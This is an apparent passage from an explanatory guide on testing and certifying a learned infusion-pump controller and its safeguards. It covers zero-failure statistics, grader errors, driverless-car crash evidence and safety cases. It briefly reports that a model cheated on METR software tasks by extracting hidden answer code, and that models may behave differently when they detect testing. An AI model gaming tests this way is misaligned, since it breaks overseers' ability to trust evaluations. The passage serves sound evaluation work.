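The mistyped body weight involves one of those decisions, because the nurse can see the child and the model can't. Reviewers are most likely to catch an error when they have information the model lacks, enough time to use it, few enough requests to read each one, and no penalty for refusing. The blame argument holds for many existing arrangements, because nobody has checked whether the reviewer catches errors. It is weaker for a hospital that has measured how many errors its nurses catch and changed the design when they caught too few.

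### What a board can test

To measure how well its nurses review proposals, the hospital could mix 40 dangerous proposals with 1,960 sound ones in a simulated ward and record which ones the nurses refuse. The table compares three invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Dangerous proposals refused (of 40) | Sound proposals refused (of 1,960) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each proposal | 30 | 98 | 93.6% |
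| Refuses at random | About 3 | About 125 | 93.6% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The overall approval rate doesn't distinguish the first reviewer from the second, although one catches ten times as many dangerous proposals as the other. For the same reason, Anthropic's 93% approval rate doesn't show whether users read the prompts. The board needs the refusal rates for both dangerous and safe proposals, because a nurse who refused everything would catch every error but leave every patient on the default rate. Qin and colleagues report that their robot-control layer blocked no legitimate actions, but they attribute this to the simulation's clear line between permitted and forbidden actions and expect false refusals in real use.

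The hospital should also keep planted errors rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare Items Often Go Missed in Visual Searches* that volunteers looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A drill in which every tenth proposal is dangerous would therefore make the nurses look more alert than they will be on an ordinary night. Spreading the same 40 errors over several months of simulated shifts would take longer but be more realistic.

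The hospital needs to measure response times in drills on the ward, with the pump connected to a test container instead of a patient. It triggers a fault without warning and measures the time until the motor changes speed. Some drills should take place at night, and some when the nurse already has another alarm to answer. The board can compare the slowest responses with how long the fault would take to harm a patient. If the responses are too slow, the hospital can change what the pump does while it waits for a nurse, which is usually more reliable than telling nurses to respond faster.

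Testers should also press the stop button when something is wrong, such as when the model's computer is frozen, the network is disconnected or the model keeps sending a high rate. The motor should go to the default rate every time. If the button works only while the model is running normally, the override isn't enforced.

These results apply only to the ward where the hospital ran the drills. Manheim and Homewood recommend recording the conditions that each form of supervision depends on, how it can fail, and when someone will review it again. For the pump, the hospital might record that one nurse watches no more than four patients. If it later gives each nurse eight, it has to repeat the drills, even though neither the model nor the pump has changed.

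## What testing can show about rare failures

The hospital's drills measure how often nurses catch a dangerous proposal, but the board also needs to know how often the pump model makes one. A few hundred test cases will probably reveal the problem if one proposal in a hundred is dangerous, but if the rate is one in a million, the hospital could test for years without seeing a failure. A test record with no failures is therefore compatible with many failure rates, and a short calculation gives the highest plausible one.

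### The zero-failure rule

A model that fails each trial with probability p passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it fails 1% of the time, it would pass 100 trials in a row about 37% of the time, so passing 100 trials is weak evidence that a model's failure probability is below 1%. The same model would pass 299 in a row just under 5% of the time, so an engineer whose model passes 299 can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%.

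For a confidence level C, the clean run must be long enough that a model with failure probability p would achieve it no more than 1 − C of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The table applies the rule to a ward where the model makes 200 proposals a day.

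| Failure probability below | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Ward time to collect the 95% trials | Average gap between failures at this limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1.5 days | Half a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 15 days | 5 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 5 months | 50 days |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | About 3 million | About 4.6 million | 41 years | 14 years |

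To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a small value p, the hospital needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Collecting them takes about three times as long as the gap between failures that the hospital wants to demonstrate. To show that the ward would see fewer than one dangerous proposal a year, the hospital would need about 219,000 trials without a failure, or three years' worth.

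The 95% describes the reliability of the test, not the probability that the model is safe. If 20 suppliers each submitted a model that fails exactly once in 1,000 proposals, about one of them would pass 2,995 trials by luck. A single supplier can get the same result by repeating the test. In 14 series of 2,995 trials, this model would have a 51% chance of completing at least one series without a failure, and a report on that series alone would look like valid evidence. The board needs the results of every series, including any that the supplier abandoned.

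The formula covers only tests with no failures. Supporting a claim of 0.1% requires about 4,740 trials if there is one failure and about 6,300 if there are two. If a supplier repairs the model after a failure, the count starts again because the repaired model is a new model.

### From one proposal to a year on the ward

A small chance of failure adds up over many actions. The probability of at least one failure in N independent actions is

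1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 1 in 10,000 and N at 10,000, this gives a 63% chance that a learned safety filter lets at least one dangerous action through. The chance is below 100% because some sets of 10,000 actions contain several failures and others contain none.

After 2,995 clean trials, the board can rule out a failure probability of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence. A model just under that limit would still make a dangerous proposal every five days on average, with a 75% chance of at least one in any week. The model may be far better than this, but the trials don't show it. The board should ask for the result as "up to six dangerous proposals a month", which it can compare with what the ward can tolerate. The same evidence supports "no failures in almost 3,000 tests", which sounds much more reassuring. The checkpoint and the nurse would stop some of those proposals, but the board has to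 measure separately how many.

### Repeated runs and the mix of patients

Suppose the hospital reaches 3,000 trials by running 30 patient records 100 times each. If the model always gives the same answer to the same record, the last 99 runs of each record add no new evidence. The hospital effectively has 30 trials, which support only a limit of 9.5%.

If the model's output varies, the extra runs add some information, though less than new patients would. Statisticians approximate the effective number of trials as

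n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per record and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 59 independent trials. Testers would have to estimate ρ from the pattern of failures, and a clean test has no failures to estimate it from. The cautious choice is to count patients instead of runs.

The patients also have to resemble those on the ward. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, give a definition of error for a learned component that makes this explicit. It is equivalent to the failure probability per demand, the chance that a component fails on one occasion when it is needed:

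failure probability = Σ [N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. N(x) is the model's output and f(x) is the correct output. The bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. The values of O(x) make up the operational profile, which describes the situations a system will encounter and how often each will occur.

Suppose a model fails once in 100 proposals for patients with failing kidneys and once in 10,000 for everyone else. Its failure probability can then differ between wards, because some wards have a higher share of patients with failing kidneys.

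| Share of patients with failing kidneys | Overall failure probability | Average gap between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the test set) | 0.02% | 25 days |
| 10% | 0.11% | 4.6 days |
| 20% | 0.21% | 2.4 days |

The failure probability is below 0.1% for the test set but not on either of the other wards. The test would probably not reveal the weakness, because only about 30 of the 2,995 test patients would have failing kidneys, and the model would pass all 30 about 74% of the time. Reporting results separately for each patient group would at least show how little evidence there is for patients with failing kidneys.

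Because the mix can change, the National Academies call for test data that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would have to keep the risk below a limit for every mix of scenarios within a stated range. For the pump, the board could require the claim to hold for any share of kidney patients up to 20%.

### Errors in the grading

The zero-failure rule holds only if the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches only a fraction r of them, the hospital needs about 1/r times as many trials. For example, if the grader catches 75% of failures, the hospital needs 3,993 trials instead of 2,995 to claim a failure rate below 0.1%.

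Having doctors judge thousands of proposals is expensive, so a developer might use a language model instead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used one to grade reports of driverless car crashes on whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Jang then tested the grader by making edits to 50 of the reports for which the correct effect on the grade was known. Adding a serious detail, such as an injury or a deployed airbag, raised the grade in 94% to 100% of cases. But edits that were irrelevant under the grading rules, such as changing the company's name, altered the grade in about 18% of cases.

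Jang also concluded that the model drifted towards the framing of the companies that ran the cars and had written the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party, but the model identified only 7 of them, despite instructions to use only the points of contact. Missing facts caused further errors. The model graded 17.9% of crashes with a deployed airbag as not worth reporting, because the written accounts never mentioned the airbag.

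The pump's grader could make the same mistakes if it read summaries written by the supplier's software. Giving it the raw pump records instead would avoid some of them. The hospital can also plant known failures among the test cases, as it did for the nurses, to measure what fraction the grader catches.

Even an accurate grader's results depend on the definition of a failure. In Jang's data, reversing crashes at first seemed to make up 10.3 times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. That count treated a crash as severe if any vehicle needed a tow afterward. Companies often tow their own cars after minor damage because the cars can't resume driving themselves. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the severe group.

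Doctors may also disagree about whether a particular infusion rate is dangerous. Bensalem and colleagues note that when people label the same input differently, no model can remove all the error. The hospital needs a rule for these disagreements before testing begins. For example, it could count a proposal as a failure if any of three doctors considers it dangerous.

### Attackers and second attempts

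An operational profile describes the inputs that arrive in ordinary work, not the ones an attacker would choose. Suppose one patient record in ten million leads the model to propose a lethal rate. Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss that record, but someone who discovers the pattern and can edit records could trigger the failure every time, making the average failure rate irrelevant.

The hospital should therefore limit its statistical claim to ordinary use and test separately for deliberate attacks. A report of failed attacks should state how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried.

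A doctor can cause a milder version of this problem without meaning any harm. If the model's answers vary and the doctor asks again whenever one looks too low, five requests give the model five chances to fail, and the doctor tends to keep the highest answer. A test that uses only the first answer each time would underestimate the danger.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

In civil aviation, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one occurrence per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand. Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that testing alone can't establish such a low failure rate for software before it enters service, even if the software is that reliable.

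In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

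Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is almost the distance RAND calculated, but RAND's calculation assumes a record with no deaths and uses a national average. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers the mileage still too low for a statistically significant result.

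Less severe crashes happen more often, so researchers can compare them sooner. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. It counts only Waymo crashes that the researchers thought a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's own comparison uses the same methods as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles.

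| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable crashes | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, non-fatal injury crashes | About 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68% to 89%) |
| Waymo, any injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
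| Waymo, serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's 95% reduction means about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, a standard calculation gives a range of about 85% to 99% for the true reduction, even if the human rate is treated as exact. This is still strong evidence that Waymo has fewer serious crashes, because the difference from human drivers is so large.

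The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

Breaking the results down by crash type or city leaves similarly small numbers. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, and its rate of such crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher according to the paper, or 4% higher according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but the Austin result is based on two crashes.

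Empty cars also bias the comparison with human drivers. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang, whose data included other companies, found that 28% of severe driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of severe human crashes. The figure was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its cars, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%. Empty cars probably explain part of the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain the reduction in airbag deployments.

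A board should also distinguish "better than human drivers" from "safe enough", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out. Another company can't use Waymo's record as evidence that its own cars are safe. Most companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Evidence after an update

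Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a useful comparison, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It assesses each new version separately before release. Pooling the miles is a reasonable way to find out whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but a fault introduced last month would be hard to detect because the older miles would dilute its effect on the crash rate.

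Frequent updates reduce how much a hospital can learn from its own records. If the supplier replaces the pump model every month, each version makes about 6,000 proposals on the ward. A month without failures supports an upper limit of only 0.05% on the failure rate, and ten years of such months don't lower that limit unless the board accepts evidence from earlier versions.

The hospital can carry some evidence forward by comparing versions. A new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different answers, so for the same mix of patients:

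p_new ≤ p_old + d

Suppose testing has shown, with 95% confidence, that the old version's failure probability is below 0.1%. The hospital replays 29,956 saved records, and both versions give the same answer every time. It can then claim, also with 95% confidence, that the probability of the two versions disagreeing is below 0.01%. Adding the two limits puts the new version's failure probability below 0.11%, with at least 90% confidence.

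If retraining changes many answers, this limit becomes too loose to be useful, but doctors can still save time by reviewing only the changed answers. The comparison also requires a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

A board has no fixed version to test if a model keeps learning in use. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. The working group, which included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, considered this restriction a reasonable first step towards certification.

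### Using evidence from before the tests

The zero-failure rule uses only test results, although a board usually has other evidence, such as design reviews or experience with a similar product. Bayesian inference can combine that evidence with the test results. But the usual method requires the board to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts, and no board could justify all of those probabilities.

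Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The board might say only that it is 80% sure the model's failure probability is no higher than 0.01%. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. It puts the whole 80% at exactly 0.01%, the worst rate the statement allows. It puts the other 20% just above 0.1%, where the model breaks the hospital's claim but is hardest to catch. After n clean trials, the probability that the claim is true is at least

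θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the 80%, ε is 0.01% and p is 0.1%. This reaches 95% after 1,731 clean trials, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule. If the board starts out 90% sure, 830 trials are enough. If it is only 50% sure, it needs 3,270, which is more than the simple rule requires.

The method doesn't test the 80% belief it starts with. If that figure reflects the supplier's optimism, the board may accept too few trials. If it comes from earlier runs of the same test cases, the board counts those runs twice. The new trials still have to be independent and represent the patients on the ward.

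Prior evidence is more useful for the checkpoint than for the model. An assessor can reasonably consider that a conventional program may have no faults. Bensalem and colleagues think this is unlikely for machine learning, because failures are too easy to find. An engineer might study the pump's short dose-limit program and be 80% sure it has no faults. That belief would also apply to the next million doses, since a program without faults doesn't wear out.

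### Testing AI agents

An agent's average success rate can hide how its failures are distributed. Consider two invented agents, each tested on 100 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 90 tasks, always fails on 10 |
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of tasks completed in all of eight runs | 43% | 90% |

A hospital could use agent B safely if it could recognise the ten kinds of task that the agent fails and keep the agent away from them. Agent A might fail on any task, so every task would need a safeguard. Testers can tell the two agents apart only by running each task several times.

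Repeated runs can also narrow the error bars, the range of uncertainty around a score. With one run per task, a score of 90% on 100 tasks has a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 96%. If testers run every task ten times, they can narrow the interval for agent A's success on these tasks to about two percentage points either side. Agent B gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so testers learn no more from 1,000 runs than from 100 about how it would do on new tasks. A report that gives the number of runs should therefore also give the number of different tasks.

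Testers can sometimes forecast rare behaviour they have not seen. A tester with access to a language model's token probabilities can calculate the chance that a prompt will produce a particular harmful answer, even if that answer never appears in testing. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing the answer, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. The tester can extend this trend to the number of prompts expected in use. The forecast assumes that the trend continues and that real prompts resemble the test prompts, so it is more useful for warning of harmful answers than for ruling them out.

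Sometimes the scoring rule matters more than the amount of data. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed software tasks. The measure was the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

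| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the middle interval is so wide. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. That would also be right for the pump, since a model that found the correct dose in the simulator's files couldn't do that on a ward. But a supplier who could choose how to count cheating after seeing the results could make the estimate more than 20 times as large. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so its test results may not predict its behaviour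 in use.

### What a board should require in a test report

The board can ask for a report in a fixed form. For the pump, it might contain these entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Dangerous proposals are below 0.1%, with 95% confidence; this allows up to one every five days on the ward |
| Version | The model, its settings, and the software and processors that ran it |
| Failure | Any rate that at least one of three doctors considers dangerous, under a rule dated before the first trial |
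| Cases | 3,200 different patients, chosen at random from last year's admissions to the ward |
| Groups | 320 of them had failing kidneys; for this group alone, the claim is below 1% |
| Grading | The doctors caught 99 of 100 planted failures |
| Other tests | The results of every series, including those that the supplier stopped early |
| Expiry | A new model version, a new ward or a kidney-patient share above 10% ends the claim |

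The 3,200 cases exceed the basic 2,995 to allow for failures that the doctors miss. The supplier should also give the board the raw results, so that someone else can score them under a different rule.

The report should state who paid for the tests and who could stop their publication. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

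Finally, the report should compare the claim with the hospital's target. If the hospital will tolerate one dangerous dose a year and the tests cannot rule out one dangerous proposal every five days, the evidence falls short by a factor of 73. The hospital can run more tests or show that the checkpoint and the nurses would stop enough of those proposals to meet the target.

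## Combining checkpoints, override and test results

To judge whether the pump meets the hospital's target of no more than one dangerous dose a year, the board has to combine results from separate tests of the model, the dose rule and the nurses.

### Multiplying the three figures

Suppose the model makes one dangerous proposal in 1,000, the dose rule misses 1% of dangerous proposals, and a nurse fails to stop 30% of those that reach the screen. The simplest calculation multiplies the three:

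0.001 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.000003

This gives 3 dangerous doses per million proposals. The model makes about 73,000 proposals a year on the ward, so about one dangerous dose would reach a patient there every 4.6 years, which is well within the target.

The multiplication is valid only if each figure describes the cases that actually reach that safeguard:

P(harm) = P(bad) × P(rule misses, given bad) × P(nurse misses, given bad and missed by the rule)

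The hospital found that nurses missed 30% of dangerous proposals, but it measured this on proposals of every kind, including rates so high that any nurse would question them. In use, the rule blocks those rates, so the dangerous proposals that reach a nurse are within the limit and look ordinary. If the nurse misses 90% of these, the result rises to 9 in a million.

Such a proposal would reach a nurse only about once in 500 days, so the hospital can't wait for examples. Testers can collect dangerous proposals from earlier tests, run them through the rule, and add the ones that pass to the nurses' drills.

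A wrong body weight is a bigger problem for the calculation. If the pump calculates its dose limit from the patient's weight, one false entry can lead the model to propose a dangerous dose and both the rule and the nurse to miss it. If this happens once in 10,000 proposals, it adds 100 dangerous doses per million.

| Assumption | Dangerous doses per million proposals | Average gap on the ward |
|---|---|---|
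| The three fail independently | 3 | 4.6 years |
| The nurse misses 90% of what passes the rule | 9 | 1.5 years |
| The three fail independently, except that a wrong weight defeats them all once in 10,000 proposals | 103 | 7 weeks |

With the wrong weights included, the total is 103, about 34 times the original estimate, and the ward would see seven or eight dangerous doses a year. Reducing the rule's misses from 1% to 0.1% would only lower the total to just over 100. A scale in the bed that caught nine in ten wrong weights would lower it to 13.

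The hospital could easily have overlooked this problem in its tests, because its 1% figure came from test records with correct weights. If wrong weights had been as common in those records as on the ward, the rule would have missed about 10% of the dangerous proposals.

### Faults that safeguards share

A common-cause failure is a single fault or circumstance that defeats several safeguards. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe one on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged "healthiest" sent the commands, but a fault in that computer kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system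 ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The same mistaken test of a computer's health had therefore disabled both the fuel transfer and the warning. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any components, because some cases are hard for all of them. In an invented example, two separately built monitors never fail on 99% of patients and each fail 10% of the time on the remaining 1%. Each monitor then has an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates predicts a joint failure once in a million cases. The true rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or once in 10,000 cases. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues observe in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure* that it is easy to claim that two diverse systems are more reliable than one, but it can be difficult to assess the pair's reliability.

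### A simple backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplication is justified. They started from Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Britain with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its assessors required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

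They call a channel (one of the two systems) "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Their result is:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. Both channels can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect.
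2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
3. The simple channel either has a fault or doesn't, whatever today's demand is. Knowing that it has one reveals nothing about whether the complex channel will fail today, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The third step would not work with two ordinary failure rates, because when one channel fails, the case is more likely to be a hard one, and the other channel is then more likely to fail too.

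The bound also assumes that the channels share almost no equipment and that the engineers have chosen the right property to protect. Assessors don't know the true probabilities either, and their beliefs about the two channels may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the probability of a fault common to both:

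P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates, excluding common faults. If C is 1 in 100,000, P_A is 1 in 1,000 and P_B is 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000, half of which comes from C. Guidance for British civil nuclear systems recommends against claiming a common-cause probability below 1 in 100,000, however good the evidence looks.

The pump's rule vetoes proposals from a model that runs all day. Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for this arrangement, with a separate term for sensors and other mechanisms that the model and the rule share. Suppose the model would break the daily limit of 100 units once in 1,000 proposals, and the board is 99% sure that the program enforcing the limit is perfect. Shared faults aside, the bound is 10 overdoses per million proposals. This figure averages a 99% chance that the program never lets such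 an overdose through and a 1% chance that it has a fault that might let every one through.

The bound covers only doses above the limit, so the board can't use its 99% confidence in the program as evidence that the rule stops 99% of all dangerous proposals.

Engineers can justify this credit for a short program because they can state exactly what it must do, prove that the code does it, and test the cases around the limit. But a single failure in the final tests is enough to disprove perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel.

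A learned monitor has no complete specification against which it could be proved correct, and testers usually find failures in it quickly. Its probability of imperfection is therefore close to 1, so multiplying the model's failure rate by it barely reduces that rate. The developer has to multiply the model's failure rate by the monitor's failure rate instead. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands, which would give one joint failure in 100 million if the failures were independent. They see no feasible way to validate that independence. Checking the joint rate directly would take about 300 million trials without a joint failure.

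A learned monitor can still be useful in front of a simple safeguard. Nuclear plants often have a control system, a limitation system that keeps the reactor within a safe range, and a shutdown system. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, but the safety claim depends on the shutdown system.

### A safety case for the pump

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six British industries use safety cases, and adapts the method for advanced AI. The adapted method is to divide the system into parts, assess each one, then look for harm that could arise from interactions between the parts. The hospital should find the wrong-weight problem at that last stage.

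The top claim needs limits. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and the research organisation MITRE, limits its top claim to when the system operates "within its defined scope". The hospital might claim that the pump will give no more than one dangerous dose a year on this ward, as long as the conditions of use hold.

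In the example below, the hospital has added a scale to each bed, and the pump rejects every proposal if the scale reading doesn't match the patient's recorded weight.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 proposal in 1,000 is dangerous | Doctors graded proposals for 3,200 patients and found no failures | The mix of patients may change |
| The rule misses fewer than 1% of dangerous proposals | It passed 1 of 500 dangerous proposals from earlier versions of the model | The new version may make different mistakes |
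| Nurses refuse at least 10% of the dangerous proposals that pass the rule | They refused 20 of 100 in drills | Nurses may be less alert on an ordinary night |
| The scale check catches at least 99% of wrong weights | Testers entered 300 false weights, and the pump refused to proceed every time | Other errors may defeat all the safeguards |

The conditions of use would name the approved model version, require a default rate set by a doctor, and allow no more than four patients per nurse and no more than 10% of patients with failing kidneys.

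On these figures, ordinary failures cause up to 9 dangerous doses per million proposals. Wrong weights add 1 more if they still occur once in 10,000 proposals and the scale check misses 1% of them. The total is then up to 10 per million, or about 0.7 dangerous doses a year, which meets the target.

Confidence in the overall claim is lower than confidence in each subclaim. Littlewood and Rushby cite the rule of multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If each of the four subclaims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%, so the board can have only 80% confidence in the overall claim.

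Bloomfield and Rushby require the evidence in an argument to support a useful claim as well as record a measurement. The hospital measured that nurses refused 20 of 100 proposals in drills. To support the useful claim that they will refuse at least 10% at work, it has to explain why the drills are enough like an ordinary night. It must also state any remaining gap as a doubt and give reasons for thinking it negligible.

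The pump's case doesn't meet this standard, because the hospital can't show that other shared errors are negligible. For example, an unrecorded dose from another ward could cause the model, the rule and the nurse all to err. A cautious board could use the nuclear limit and allow 10 in a million for all shared errors, including wrong weights. The total would be 19 in a million, or 1.4 dangerous doses a year, which misses the target.

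### Questions for the hospital

The board could use the safety case to prepare its questions:

1. Which patients, wards and model version does the claim cover, and for how long?
2. Did testers measure each safeguard on the cases that get past the safeguards before it?
3. Which single error could defeat the model, the rule and the nurse together, and who looked for one?
4. Which dangerous doses would the rule permit even if its program were perfect?
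5. What harm follows when a safeguard acts unnecessarily?
6. Which figures did the hospital measure, and which did it estimate?
7. Who has tried to show that the pump is unsafe?

American Airlines Flight 903 shows why the board should ask about unnecessary action. In May 1997 the pilots of this Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the main instrument displays. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, so a more reliable program would have triggered the same reset. The scale check could cause similar trouble if a visitor sat on the bed and the pump returned to its default rate while the patient needed more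 of the drug.

The last question addresses an old weakness of safety cases. The people who write them want approval and may leave out a serious danger without the reviewers noticing, a criticism that Clymer and colleagues attribute to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. After the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave proposed "risk cases", which would focus on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a risk case and that it be reviewed alongside the developer's safety case. The experts could include someone who knows how to attack learned models. Kapusta and colleagues warn that a safety board might confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that manipulated sensor data could make the robot move dangerously.

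### Three verdicts

The board could approve the pump for the whole ward if the claim met the target even with a cautious allowance for shared errors. Approval would still depend on the conditions of use, and a new model version would need a new decision.

At 19 dangerous doses per million proposals, the evidence supports approval with limits and an expiry date. The board might allow the pump on half the ward's beds for six months. With about 100 proposals a day, the expected number of dangerous doses falls to 0.7 a year. This limits the total harm but does not reduce the risk to each patient who uses the pump, so the board should also be satisfied that the treatment justifies that risk.

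Clymer and colleagues similarly limit approval to a fixed "deployment window" and require a new assessment to extend it. They would also revoke approval immediately if new evidence undermined the safety case. The hospital could agree in advance that any dangerous dose, or any shared error not covered in the safety case, would suspend the approval.

Six months without harm would prove little by itself. The pump would make about 18,000 proposals in that time, and by the zero-failure rule a clean record would rule out only harm rates above about 164 in a million. The board would learn more from what the safeguards caught. If the hospital's estimates are right, the rule should block about 18 dangerous proposals and the scales should find about two wrong weights. Fifty blocked proposals would be strong evidence that the model is worse than claimed, even if no patient came to harm.

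Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related method called bootstrapping. A new system initially needs only enough evidence to justify its first year, when few copies are in use, and that year's experience then helps to justify the next. The method relies on strong prior confidence that the system has no faults. They caution that systems with machine-learning components may not qualify, so the hospital could use bootstrapping more easily for the dose rule than for the model.

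The board should refuse if the safeguards don't work as described or the estimated harm is far above the target. Without the scale check, the pump would cause about 109 dangerous doses per million proposals, or eight a year, and restricting it to half the beds would still leave four a year. A technician's laptop that could bypass the rule and set the motor speed would also justify refusal, whatever the other figures were. When the board refuses, it can tell the hospital which change or missing test would let it reconsider.

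### How much credit to give the model

The pump's safety case bases its estimate of 1 dangerous proposal in 1,000 on the model's test results. Bloomfield and Rushby would avoid using such results to support a critical claim. In its purest form, their "dependability" approach does not rely on learned parts for safety. They contrast it with a "trustworthiness" approach, which accepts evidence about the learned parts, and they see a range of positions between the two.

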